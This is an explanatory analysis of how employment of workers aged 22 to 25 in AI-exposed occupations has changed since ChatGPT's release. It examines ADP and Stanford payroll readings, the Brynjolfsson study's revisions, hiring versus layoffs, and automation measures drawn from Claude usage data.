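By contrast, Richardson reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 across all occupations was down 1.3% in July. About 38% of them worked in the most exposed group in November 2022, and probably slightly fewer do now. A 3.0% decline in that group therefore accounts for roughly 1.1 of the 1.3 percentage points.

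Employment also fell among workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed occupations, though less than among those aged 22 to 25. In the least exposed occupations, employment grew for the older group and was flat for the younger one. As a result, the July gap between the most and least exposed occupations was wider for the older group, at 3.9 points, than for the younger group, at 3.0 points. In June, the gap was wider for the younger group, at 4.3 points compared with 3.5.

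That doesn't necessarily mean employers have started to turn away people in their late twenties. Someone who was 23 when ChatGPT came out was 26 or 27 by July 2026. If firms hired fewer 23-year-olds in 2023, they will have fewer 26-year-olds on the payroll in 2026, even if they treat 26-year-olds as before. Headcounts by age can't separate this delayed effect from a new fall in demand.

### The streak since October 2023

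Richardson described June as the 33rd straight month of contraction for early-career workers in highly exposed jobs, a run that began in October 2023. The contraction continued in July, the 34th month.

The streak counts year-over-year declines, so it doesn't mean that firms shed young workers 34 months in a row. Employment could rise every June, when graduates start work, without breaking the streak, as long as it stayed below the previous June's level.

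The decline may have started before October 2023. The first reading in the streak compares that month with October 2022, so employment must have peaked before then. The streak began before 2024, when the decline first became statistically significant in the 2025 study's strictest regression.

Neighboring readings overlap heavily, so 34 in a row amount to fewer than 34 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a company employs 100 young programmers, lets 10 go in one month and then keeps the number at 90. Its year-over-year change will be −10% for 12 months in a row, although it cut jobs only once. A single bad month can therefore produce a 12-month streak, but a 34-month streak takes at least three separate declines, each no more than a year after the last.

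The streak is still good evidence that the decline was persistent. July employment fell from a year earlier in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Every month from October to June has also had three annual declines, while August and September have had two. A one-time correction after the pandemic hiring boom would have dropped out of the year-over-year figures by now, unless it was spread over several years.

It is harder to tell how unusual the streak is. Five years of payroll data allow only 48 year-over-year comparisons, and the streak covers the last 34. The other 14 run from August 2022 to September 2023, which was not a normal period for hiring. The dashboard has no pre-pandemic data, so we can't use it to check whether young workers in these occupations had similar streaks before the pandemic.

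### Two measures that are easy to mix up

ADP's June and July posts used different measures of the decline for exposed early-career workers. The 3.8% decline in Richardson's June post is the annual rate since November 2022, based on data to April. The 4.3% decline in the July post is the year-over-year change for June.

Side by side, the two measures show how the past year compares with the average year since ChatGPT.

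| Workers | Exposure | Annual rate, November 2022 to April 2026 | Year over year, June 2026 | Year over year, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 to 25 | Most exposed | −3.8% | −4.3% | −3.0% |
| Aged 22 to 25 | Least exposed | +2.0% | Flat | Flat |
| All ages | Most exposed | +1.1% | −0.2% | +0.1% |
| All ages | Least exposed | +2.0% | +0.6% | +1.1% |

Employment of exposed early-career workers was falling about as fast in mid-2026 as it had on average since 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab wrote at launch that the declines "not only persist, but deepen". These figures support that claim in the sense that employment keeps falling further below its starting level, but they don't show the decline speeding up.

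The comparison group changed more. Young people's employment in the least exposed occupations had grown by 2.0% a year and then stopped growing. The gap between the two groups still widened, by 4.3 points over the year to June and 3.0 points over the year to July, but more slowly than the average of 5.8 points a year since 2022. Employment growth for workers of all ages also slowed, by roughly similar amounts in the most and least exposed occupations, which suggests a generally weaker job market at the sampled firms.

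The annual divergence can shrink while the accumulated gap keeps growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put that gap at 19% in June 2026, using broader groups of occupations.

### How much one month can tell

Between June and July, the decline for exposed early-career workers eased from 4.3% to 3.0%. This looks like a marked improvement. But a year-over-year change depends on two months, and either can move it:

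$$\frac{1+y_{\text{July}}}{1+y_{\text{June}}} = \frac{N_{\text{July 2026}}\,/\,N_{\text{June 2026}}}{N_{\text{July 2025}}\,/\,N_{\text{June 2025}}}$$

Here $y$ is the year-over-year change in 2026 and $N$ is the number of workers. The left side is 0.970 divided by 0.957, or about 1.014. The ratio of July to June employment for these workers was therefore about 1.4% higher in 2026 than in 2025. Firms may have hired more graduates than usual in July 2026, or a normal number after hiring unusually few in July 2025. The published percentages fit both explanations equally well.

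The improvement also involves few people. The sample had about 130,000 early-career workers in the most exposed occupations in November 2022 and has perhaps 115,000 now, so 1.4% is about 1,600 people across some 25,000 firms. If a few large banks and consultancies moved their trainees' start date from June to July, that could account for much of the improvement.

ADP's headlines give even more weight to smaller changes. In its June post, ADP announced that employment in AI-exposed occupations had "contracted", and in its July post that it "rose slightly". The two readings differ by 0.3 percentage points, or around 5,500 people in a group of more than 1.8 million.

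The June and July figures also rest on slightly different sets of firms, whereas the equation above assumes that the firms are the same.

Neither Stanford nor ADP publishes margins of error with the readings. The margin that pollsters report would not fit well, because the dashboard counts everyone with an occupation code at the sampled firms and so has no sampling error as a description of those firms. The uncertainty lies in how well those firms, which were not chosen at random, represent other employers. Publishing the typical size of the month-to-month swings would be more useful. The written figures cover only two consecutive months, so they give readers just one such swing for early-career workers.

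The move from −4.3% to −3.0% is therefore too small to call a recovery. Establishing one would take several more months of smaller declines, preferably with past months recalculated for the same firms. The reading's sign is more reliable than its exact size, because it has stayed negative for nearly three years despite seasonal changes.

### The four occupations

The dashboard has separate charts for four occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes the trends since November 2022 in words, without percentages.

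| Occupation | Exposure group | Ages 22 to 25 | Older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Most exposed | Large decline | Modest declines in the next-youngest groups, growth above them |
| Customer service representatives | Most exposed | Noticeable decline | Noticeable decline at 26 to 30, growth above 30 |
| Stock clerks | Second least exposed | Little relationship between age and trend | Little relationship between age and trend |
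| Home health aides | Least and second least exposed | Larger gains than at any other age | Smaller gains |

At the launch, Richardson said that employment of early-career software developers had fallen 20% since ChatGPT's release and that older developers had seen no decline. The second claim is too simple, because developers just above the youngest group saw modest declines. The 20% is close to the 2025 study's figure for July 2025, so either the decline has slowed a great deal since then or Richardson was quoting an old number. The starting points differ slightly, since the study measured from the late-2022 peak.

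The clearest change from 2025 is at ages 26 to 30. In the original study, employment at those ages was mostly flat for both software developers and customer service representatives. By July 2026, the lab reported declines in both occupations. This fits the overall readings for the age group and, as with those readings, may reflect people who weren't hired when they were younger and would now be in this group.

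Home health aides and stock clerks serve as a comparison. Employment is growing faster among young aides than older ones, which would be surprising if employers had become reluctant to hire young people in general. But two occupations can't rule out a general reluctance, and demand for home care has its own causes, such as an aging population.

The dashboard's choice of occupations also makes the contrast look neater than it is. It leaves out the two intermediate occupations from the 2025 study, where the patterns were milder, and takes its examples only from the top and bottom of the exposure scale.

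A wider set of charts groups occupations by how people use Claude. Among early-career workers, employment fell or grew less in occupations where a high share of that use was automation. The lab found no clear relationship between complementary use and employment. Richardson was more optimistic in a June post, writing that occupations "primed for AI augmentation" had shown more lasting growth than those where people use AI to automate. The lab's description supports the warning about automation but not the idea that working alongside AI protects jobs.

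### Women and men

Employment has grown more slowly for early-career women than for early-career men, and the lab finds two reasons. Women are more likely to work in exposed occupations, and their employment has grown more slowly than men's within the same exposure group.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the most exposed group | 43.8% | 32.4% |
| Share in the second most exposed group | 21.2% | 18.1% |
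| Annual rate since November 2022, most exposed | −4.5% | −2.5% |
| Annual rate since November 2022, least exposed | +1.3% | +2.7% |
| Past year, most exposed | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Past year, least exposed | −3.6% | +1.1% |

These figures were already on the page in July, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab left them unchanged through the October update. They can't describe July's data, because the overall decline that month was 3.0%, smaller than the decline listed for either sex. June's overall decline of 4.3% lies between the two, as an overall figure should.

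The lab concludes that the differences related to AI come largely from the different jobs that women and men hold. It gives no numerical split, but a rough one is possible. Suppose employment in both of the two most exposed groups changed at the rates listed for the most exposed, and employment in the other three at the rates for the least exposed. Early-career women have 65.0% of their jobs in the two exposed groups, and men 50.5%. The annual rates since November 2022 are then:

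- **Women:** 0.650 × (−4.5%) + 0.350 × 1.3% = −2.5%
- **Men:** 0.505 × (−2.5%) + 0.495 × 2.7% = +0.1%
- **Women, if they held the same mix of jobs as men:** 0.505 × (−4.5%) + 0.495 × 1.3% = −1.6%

The growth gap between women and men is about 2.5 points a year. Giving women the same mix of jobs as men would close about 0.8 points of it, or a third. The other 1.7 points come from slower growth for women within the exposure groups.

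This is consistent with the lab's conclusion, which covers only the part of the gap related to exposure. Women's employment grew 1.4 points more slowly than men's even in the least exposed occupations, where AI is an unlikely explanation. In the most exposed occupations the difference was 2.0 points, so only the extra 0.6 is related to exposure. Averaged over all jobs, that extra amounts to about 0.3 points, compared with 0.8 from the mix of jobs, so the lab is right that the mix matters more for the exposure-related part. But more than half of the total gap, 1.4 of 2.5 points, has no visible connection to AI exposure.

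The past year fits this account less well. Over that period, the gap between women and men was 2.3 points in the most exposed group and 4.7 points in the least exposed. The lab writes that the gaps are slightly larger in the more exposed occupations, which is true of the rates since 2022 but not of the past year. Employment among young women fell in both groups, and the difference between the groups was only 1.8 points, compared with 4.2 points among young men.

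The least exposed group is a weak basis for conclusions about women, however, because it includes few of them. Employment among the group's early-career workers fell 3.6% for women and grew 1.1% for men, yet ADP reported a flat reading overall for June, which implies that only about a quarter of these workers are women. That is perhaps 5,000 or 6,000 women in the whole sample, so the 3.6% decline represents around 200 jobs.

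## Do the 2026 readings extend the 2025 finding?

The 2026 readings mostly extend the 2025 finding. By June 2026, employment of early-career workers in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of less-exposed workers of the same age. The shortfall was 15% in the July 2025 data. Both figures come from the August 12, 2026 revision of the 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. But the within-firm estimate behind the 2025 headlines has shrunk for the most exposed group, and the gap is probably widening more slowly than before.

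The revision is more an update than an independent test. The first version already included 32 of the 43 months it covers, from November 2022 to June 2026, and the data for the other 11 come from the same payroll company.

### The 19% shortfall, step by step

Brynjolfsson and colleagues pool the two most exposed quintiles and compare them with the other three. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Suppose both sets of occupations started with 1,000 young workers:

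1. The exposed occupations now have 1,000 × 0.89 = 890.
2. The less exposed occupations now have 1,000 × 1.10 = 1,100. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have 1,100 too.
3. 890 divided by 1,100 is 0.81, so the exposed occupations are 19% short.

As a formula:

$$\text{shortfall} = 1 - \frac{E_t / E_0}{L_t / L_0} = 1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

$E$ is the number of young workers in exposed occupations and $L$ the number in less exposed ones. The subscript $0$ stands for November 2022 and $t$ for the latest month.

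In the example, 210 workers are missing. The percentage depends on what we divide them by:

- **21 percentage points** is the distance between −11% and +10%, or 210 as a share of the 1,000 workers at the start.
- **19%** is 210 as a share of the 1,100 workers there would have been. This is the kept-pace shortfall.
- **24%** is 210 as a share of the 890 workers there are. Employment in the exposed occupations would have to grow by that much to catch up.

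The share of jobs lost is 11%, which differs from all of these figures. Of the 210 missing workers, 110 reflect an actual decline and 100 reflect growth that happened only in the less exposed occupations, so nearly half of the shortfall depends on how much the comparison group grew.

So it matters where the comparison group's growth came from. Suppose 100 graduates who would have become customer service representatives become nursing aides instead. If each group started with 1,000 workers, the exposed occupations now have 900 and the less exposed ones 1,100. The shortfall is 18% even though just as many young people have jobs as before, because each of those graduates both shrinks the exposed group and adds to the comparison group.

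Something like this may explain part of the 19%. The exposed quintiles held about 57% of early-career jobs in November 2022, so their decline lowered the age group's total employment by about 6 percentage points. Growth in the other quintiles added back about 4 points, leaving a net decline of 1.9%. The payroll records can't show how many people in those added jobs would otherwise have found exposed ones.

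But diversion can't be the full explanation. If young people had only moved from one kind of job to another, their total employment should have grown about as much as other workers' did. Instead it shrank slightly, while employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among workers aged 35 to 40.

### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not one series

The third headline figure uses a different measure from the first two, so the three-point rises between versions don't show a steady climb. The 13% and 16% came from the within-firm regression, which compared the most exposed quintile with the least exposed. The 19% comes from simple headcounts in the broader groups described above, regardless of employer.

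The table separates the two measures and gives the within-firm estimates as properly converted percentages, so the first two are 11% and 14% instead of the published 13% and 16%.

| Version | Data through | Published headline | Kept-pace shortfall | Within-firm decline, most exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | 15% | 11% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Not given | 14% |
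| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | 19% | 5% |

The like-for-like comparison is therefore 15% to 19%. On the old measure, the latest figure is lower than both earlier ones. It is also no longer statistically significant, because an estimate at least that far from zero would occur about one time in four if there were no real difference.

The 5% decline comes from applying the August 2025 rules for choosing firms to the new data. Under looser rules, which let in more and smaller firms, the decline is about 7% and statistically significant. The finding has held up better in the second most exposed quintile, where the within-firm decline went from 10% in August 2025 to 12% under the same rules, and is 11% under the looser ones. Young workers in exposed jobs still seem to be losing ground inside firms, but the decline is now larger in the second most exposed quintile than in the most exposed one,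 the opposite of what we would expect if more exposure meant fewer jobs for young people.

Besides adding more months, Brynjolfsson and colleagues changed how they prepare the data. They improved the table that links ADP's occupation codes to the exposure scores and began filling in missing occupation codes. The simple headcounts look similar after these changes, but the within-firm estimates changed considerably, as the researchers acknowledge in both the paper and their summary of it. They write that the within-firm results still point in the same direction while "becoming more sensitive to specification choices", and that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI causes and how well it applies to the broader economy.

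They justify the new headline by saying that the simpler comparison "requires no modeling choices". Any reader can check the division, which is a real advantage, but the comparison still requires choices about data, such as which quintiles to pool and whether to fill in missing codes. How the quintiles are grouped doesn't seem to matter much. The dashboard's headline figures compare the most exposed quintile with the least exposed one. Their levels for April 2026 were about 87.6 and 107.0, which is a shortfall of 18%.

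The simpler measure also protects less against misleading comparisons. If a software company went from 100 young developers to 80 because its product was failing, while a nursing home chain went from 100 young aides to 110, the kept-pace shortfall would be 27%. The within-firm regression would not pick up this gap, because neither employer has both kinds of worker to compare.

The authors switched to a measure that shows a larger gap just as the old one weakened, which is awkward timing. They disclosed the weakening, but anyone who reads only the three headlines will get the wrong impression.

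### Has the gap "widened steadily"?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the divergence has "widened steadily" since they first documented it, with the shortfall rising from 15% to 19%. They give the 15% as the shortfall "at the July 2025 data vintage" and do not say explicitly whether they recalculated it after repairing the data. If they didn't, some of the increase could come from the repairs. Filling in missing codes lowers the June 2026 level for the most exposed quintile from 0.92 to 0.88, a difference as large as the whole increase in the shortfall.

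The dashboard's readings suggest the widening is real. For June 2026, Richardson reported a year-over-year decline of 4.3% for early-career workers in the most exposed occupations and no change in the least exposed. A shortfall of 15% means a ratio of 0.85. If that ratio falls by 4.3%, it becomes 0.85 × 0.957 = 0.81, a shortfall of 19%. The match is partly luck, since the dashboard uses narrower groups and the period is a month longer. But one year of decline at the dashboard's rate is enough to produce the widening.

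The next thing to check is the speed. Both available measures suggest that the gap has been widening more slowly of late.

| Measure | Longer-run pace | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Kept-pace shortfall | 5.6 points a year, November 2022 to July 2025 | 4.4 points a year, July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Dashboard growth gap, most against least exposed | 5.8 points a year, November 2022 to April 2026 | 4.3 points in the year to June 2026, 3.0 in the year to July |

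In the first row, the shortfall grew by 15 points over 32 months, or about 5.6 points a year, and then by 4 points over 11 months. Because the published shortfalls are whole numbers, the recent increase could be anything from 3 to 5 points, or 3.3 to 5.5 points a year. The top of that range is very close to the earlier rate.

The second row shows the difference between the two groups' growth rates. The longer-run average of 5.8 points comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's annual rates of −3.8% and +2.0%, and it already includes most of the past year. If we take out one year at 4.3 points, the remaining years average about 6.4, so the past year differs from the earlier period somewhat more than the table shows.

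This slowdown is easy to miss in press coverage. Fortune (2026) described employment of young workers in highly exposed jobs as "now shrinking at 3.8% per year", but 3.8% is the average annual decline since ChatGPT's release. A reader who also takes the 2.0% growth in the least exposed jobs as current will think the gap is widening by almost 6 points a year, but in the latest readings it is widening by 3 to 4 points a year.

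It is unclear how much the slowdown means. The June and July readings overlap so heavily that they are almost one observation, and the published summaries give only averages and endpoints, not year-over-year gaps for 2024 or 2025. The gap may have widened by 9 points in one year and by 4 to 5 in the others, in which case the past year was ordinary and one unusual year raised the average. The monthly lines on the dashboard could show whether this happened.

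If the gap is widening more slowly, that also wouldn't mean exposed young workers are doing better, since the slowdown comes mainly from the end of growth in the least exposed occupations. If young people's employment in those occupations also began to fall by 4% a year, the gap would stop widening, but young workers as a whole would be worse off.

"Steadily" is therefore fair in the sense that the gap has kept growing, but it is doubtful that the pace has held up. The authors write that they do not know whether the patterns will "accelerate, stabilize, or reverse".

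### Why total employment barely moves

A 19% shortfall may not be visible in total employment because it affects a small group. Early-career workers made up 7.4% of the dashboard's sample in November 2022. If about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed quintiles, as in the paper's sample, the affected group was about 4.2% of the dashboard's sample, or some 194,000 of 4.6 million people.

An 11% decline among young workers in exposed jobs is about 21,000 jobs, which lowers total employment by less than half a percent. The full shortfall, including the growth that didn't happen, is about 41,000 jobs, or 0.9% of the total. In the paper's sample, total employment grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026. If that group had kept pace, it would have grown by about 7.2%.

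Older workers in the same occupations mostly haven't fallen behind, and the total would look different if they had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the percentage change in employment between the most and least exposed occupations within each age group, without adjusting for other factors. They did this for firms with records since 2018, their preferred sample for this comparison, and for the larger set of firms with records since 2021.

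| Age | Gap, firms since 2018 (points) | Gap, firms since 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| 26 to 30 | −4.8 | −7.4 |
| 31 to 34 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| 35 to 40 | +0.1 | −3.2 |
| 41 to 49 | +3.1 | +1.7 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The gap for the youngest group is statistically significant in both samples. At ages 26 to 30 it is significant only among firms with records since 2021, and above 30 it is significant in neither sample. The authors' phrase "no comparable gap" is accurate for experienced workers, but "no gap" would be an overstatement for people in their late twenties and perhaps for those in their early thirties. In the 2021 sample, the early-thirties group has a significant gap of 5.8 points in the second most exposed quintile.

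Within the exposed occupations, growth among older workers also masks the decline among the youngest. Employment in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49, compared with an 11% decline among the youngest. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 4%, somewhat less than the average for the sample.

The two most exposed quintiles hold 66% of all workers in the dashboard's sample. If employment in those quintiles had fallen 21 points behind employment in less exposed jobs for workers of every age, as it did for the youngest, total employment would be lower by about 14% of its November 2022 level, a drop that would be obvious without the dashboard.

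## Are young workers being laid off or not hired, and in which jobs?

Employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs has fallen mostly because firms are hiring fewer of them. There is no sign that more of those already employed are leaving. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks over to AI. Base pay has hardly changed. The dashboard's charts show only how many people are on the payroll, so the evidence on hiring and pay comes from the August 2026 paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

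### How employment can fall without layoffs

The number of young workers on a payroll rises with new hires and falls with departures, but it also changes as workers age into or out of the group. For example, a call center that never dismisses anyone might have 100 representatives aged 22 to 25. About a quarter of them would turn 26 each year, and anyone who left the company would have resigned.

| Representatives aged 22 to 25 | Usual year | Year with less hiring |
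|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 |
| Turn 26 | −25 | −25 |
| Resign | −30 | −24 |
| New hires | +55 | +39 |
| At the end | 100 | 90 |

In the second year, young employment at the call center falls by 10%, entirely because of reduced hiring. Nobody loses a job, and six fewer people than usual resign, but the call center hires 16 fewer people, which leaves it with ten fewer young workers.

### Hiring and separations since 2022

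Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears on a firm's payroll after being absent the month before, and a separation when a worker is absent after being on the payroll the month before. They add up hires and separations separately over 12 months and divide each total by the group's headcount a year earlier. In the example, the hiring rate falls from 55% to 39% and the separation rate from 30% to 24%.

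They find that hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at every age and exposure level. Among young workers, separation rates fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. If firms were pushing out young staff because of AI, we would expect a smaller drop in the highly exposed occupations. But a gap in hiring rates between more and less exposed young workers opened after 2022. They also found little change in how many workers aged out of the group or moved to occupations with a different exposure level.

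The authors caution that hiring and separations affect each other. When fewer people resign, firms have fewer vacancies to fill, so part of any fall in hiring may reflect lower turnover. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) identifies a general hiring slowdown as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties, and that slowdown could also produce some of this pattern.

Government data also suggest that the employment decline is mainly due to reduced hiring. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, attributes most of the decline among workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries to fewer hires. The Dallas Fed, citing research by its economist Tyler Atkinson, says employment has fallen among workers under 25 because new entrants are less likely to find jobs, not because of layoffs.

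Tucker also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employment had shrunk. The recovery therefore doesn't mean that the entry-level jobs have come back. Suppose a firm with 100 young workers usually hires 40 a year. If it shrinks to 80 young workers and hires 32 a year, its hiring rate is 40% again, but it hires eight fewer people a year than before.

### Could layoffs still be rising?

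The payroll evidence makes a wave of layoffs unlikely, but it doesn't rule out some increase in layoffs. Separations include resignations and layoffs, and the paper doesn't report them separately. If resignations at the call center fell from 30 to 14 while it laid off ten people, total separations would still fall from 30 to 24. This is plausible because people tend to keep their jobs when new ones are hard to find.

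The sample also leaves out some layoffs, because the paper measures these flows only at firms with continuous records since January 2018. A company that closed in 2024 and dismissed everyone isn't included.

Unemployment insurance claims are a more direct measure of layoffs, since people who resign generally can't collect benefits. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) sorts the state's claims by the AI exposure of each person's last job. Through May 2026, it showed no statewide surge linked to AI. But claims rose after ChatGPT's release among college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations, and they stayed high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite this result as broadly consistent with theirs, but it suggests there were layoffs in at least one group of exposed workers, and their data do not show layoffs.

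The California Policy Lab's tracker of unemployment claims can't show whether early-career workers are being laid off or not hired. Its charts leave out ages 16 to 25 because the numbers are too noisy, though the data download includes them. Some young people also haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits, so their layoffs don't appear in the claims data.

### Is "displacement" the right word?

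The payroll data show no sign that AI is displacing young workers in the usual sense, where someone loses an existing job, for example because a factory closed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the pattern in separations as "the opposite of what displacement would imply."

But they also use "displacement" to mean a fall in the number of jobs. When they report no widespread "job displacement", their evidence is that total employment has kept growing. A firm can cut jobs without dismissing anyone. It is more accurate to say that exposed occupations have fewer openings for beginners than that young workers are losing their jobs to AI.

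A 24-year-old who is laid off may receive severance pay and unemployment benefits, but a graduate who never got an offer usually receives neither. The graduate also doesn't appear in the payroll records, so they don't show whether that person found another kind of job, went back to school or is unemployed.

### How Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude

Between November 2022 and June 2026, early-career employment rose in about 30% of the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with about 60% of the least exposed. One possible reason employment trends differ between occupations is that people use AI differently in different jobs.

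The evidence on how people use AI comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude to work tasks in the O\*NET database. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) divides the conversations into five types, of which two count as automation and three as augmentation, or complementary usage.

| Type | Counts as | Example |
|---|---|---|
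| Directive | Automation | Asking Claude to format a technical document |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Pasting in one error message after another until a program runs |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Drafting a marketing plan together and refining it |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asking how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asking Claude to check a database query |

Claude sorts the conversations into these five types or "none of the above". An occupation's automation share is the percentage of conversations about its tasks that fall into the first two types, and its augmentation share is the percentage in the other three.

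An occupation can have low shares of both automation and augmentation because some conversations fit neither category. In the March 2025 data, production supervisors were in the lowest group on both measures. Accountants and receptionists were in the highest group for automation, and registered nurses and chief executives were in the highest group for augmentation.

### Automation, complementary usage and employment

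The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's charts show weaker early-career employment in occupations with higher automation shares, but no clear pattern for augmentation shares. Occupations with high automation shares also tend to have more Claude use overall. In the March 2025 data, the average occupation in the lowest automation group accounted for 0.05% of conversations, compared with 0.73% in the highest. The apparent effect of automation could therefore be an effect of heavier AI use in general.

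To separate the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put all three measures into one regression, which they run separately for each age group:

$$\Delta_o = a + b_1 A_o + b_2 C_o + b_3 U_o + \epsilon_o$$

- $\Delta_o$ is the percentage change in employment in occupation $o$ from November 2022 to June 2026.
- $A_o$, $C_o$ and $U_o$ are the occupation's automation share, complementary-usage share and overall Claude use. Each is measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely occupations differ.
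- $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ are the results of interest. Each shows how employment growth differs between occupations that are one standard deviation apart on one measure but equal on the other two.
- $a$ is a constant, and $\epsilon_o$ is the variation that the equation leaves unexplained.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automation (a coefficient of about −0.10). Larger occupations count for more in this estimate.

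The table gives the coefficients in percentage points. In each pair, the first figure uses the March 2025 release of the index, and the second pools three later releases. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Age | Automation | Complementary usage |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | −9.8\* / −8.4\* | +1.6 / −1.0 |
| 26 to 30 | −3.6\* / −4.1\* | +1.0 / −0.2 |
| 31 to 34 | −1.7 / −1.8 | +1.4 / −0.1 |
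| 35 to 40 | −1.4 / −1.8\* | +0.4 / −1.2 |
| 41 to 49 | −0.8 / −0.8 | +2.4\* / +2.4\* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 / −0.4 | +1.5 / +1.4\* |

The link between automation and lower employment is strongest for the youngest workers and almost disappears after 40, a pattern the authors call their "most direct evidence on mechanism". Overall AI use has no significant link with employment at ages 22 to 25, so the kind of use seems to matter more than the amount.

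The results for complementary usage are weaker. At ages 41 to 49, each standard deviation of complementary usage is associated with 2.4 points more employment growth (coefficient +0.024), a quarter the size of the automation result for the youngest workers. For early-career workers, the estimate is close to zero and changes sign between releases. The 2025 versions of the paper reported that early-career employment was growing in the occupations with the most augmentation. The August 2026 version says only that employment is "flat or rising" where usage complements workers, and calls the pattern in the newer data "mixed".

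The two releases measure AI use at different times, but both are compared with the same employment changes, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems.

### What Claude records can and cannot measure

The biggest weakness of this evidence is that it uses one company's users to represent everyone who uses AI. If insurers automate claims with another company's model, the index doesn't count it. The index also classifies conversations by task, without data on the user's occupation, so a student who asks Claude to do an accounting assignment can raise the automation share for accountants. This matters because Handa and colleagues found that schoolwork made up a notable part of directive conversations.

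They also point out that people may edit Claude's answers after leaving the chat. A lawyer who asks for a draft contract and spends the afternoon rewriting it has collaborated with AI, but the conversation looks like automation.

The automation share also depends on which customers Anthropic counts. The March 2025 release covers only Claude's consumer app, while later releases include the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that about 40% of consumer queries and 70% of API queries in the September 2025 release counted as automation. The consumer figure looks low, because the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) on the same release puts directive conversations alone at 39% of the total. Still, businesses plausibly automate more than individuals do.

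The share of consumer conversations that were directive rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% eight months later. The employment changes start in November 2022, two years before the first usage data. Reduced hiring may also affect how people use Claude, since a team that has stopped hiring juniors may give Claude the work juniors used to do.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

The 2025 paper suggested that AI affects beginners first because it replaces book-learning more easily than experience. The August 2026 version calls these codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge can be written down and taught, like the rules for deducting business expenses. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, like an accountant's sense that a client's figures are too neat. Experienced workers, who have both, may become more productive when AI handles the routine work.

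The new version also makes a first attempt to test this idea, but it describes two different ways of measuring the two kinds of knowledge. In the main text, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they use the education an occupation requires as a proxy for codified knowledge, and the work experience and on-the-job training it requires as a proxy for tacit knowledge. They supplement both with related O\*NET categories.

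The appendix, which is supposed to give the details, instead describes scores from GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model:

1. The model reads each of 7,514 job titles with its description and rates the job from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge. In a separate request, it does the same for tacit knowledge.
2. The researchers average the ratings of all job titles that belong to an occupation.
3. They label each occupation high or low on each kind of knowledge, depending on whether it is above or below the average across workers in November 2022. This gives four groups, such as high codified and low tacit.

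The published chart uses these four groups. Employment grew more slowly for early-career workers in occupations high in codified knowledge, and faster for older workers in occupations high in tacit knowledge. Both results fit the explanation.

However, the result for young workers is no longer significant after controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Jobs that need a lot of codified knowledge are largely jobs that need a degree, so the data can't separate this explanation from some other problem affecting graduate jobs. The result for tacit knowledge among experienced workers does hold up, so the theory is better supported as an explanation of why older workers are doing well than of why younger ones are not.

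The ratings raise a further doubt because the model's instructions list customer service as an example of tacit knowledge, yet it is one of the best-known cases of falling early-career employment. Customer service may still have been placed in the low-tacit group, since the final score also depends on the job description, but the example shows how much the results depend on the researchers' definitions.

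Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results "purely suggestive" in the paper. In their summary for general readers, they write that the distinction "appears important", but the test is too rough to support that.

### Why hasn't pay changed?

Employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less-exposed jobs. Base pay, however, has followed similar trends at all ages and exposure levels, though we might expect employers to pay young workers in exposed jobs less if they wanted fewer of them.

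However, average pay can hide a decline in hiring. Suppose a firm has five new graduates earning $50,000 each and five 25-year-olds earning $60,000 each, an average of $55,000. If it hires only two graduates the next year and still has five 25-year-olds, the average rises to about $57,100 without anyone getting a raise.

To deal with this problem, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at two groups:

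- **People who stayed at the same firm:** base pay, adjusted for inflation, grew more slowly in more exposed jobs. This was true of older workers too, and the differences were small compared with those in employment.
- **New hires:** starting pay for young workers had no obvious relationship with exposure. For older hires, it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs.

Young software developers are a partial exception. After ChatGPT's release, their base pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay, though the difference later narrowed. The authors suggest that firms may have cut back mainly on lower-paid engineers, which would raise average pay as in the example.

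Base salary also leaves out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which make up more of the pay in many of the most exposed occupations. Tucker found in government records that earnings growth slowed slightly for early-career workers in the most exposed industries.

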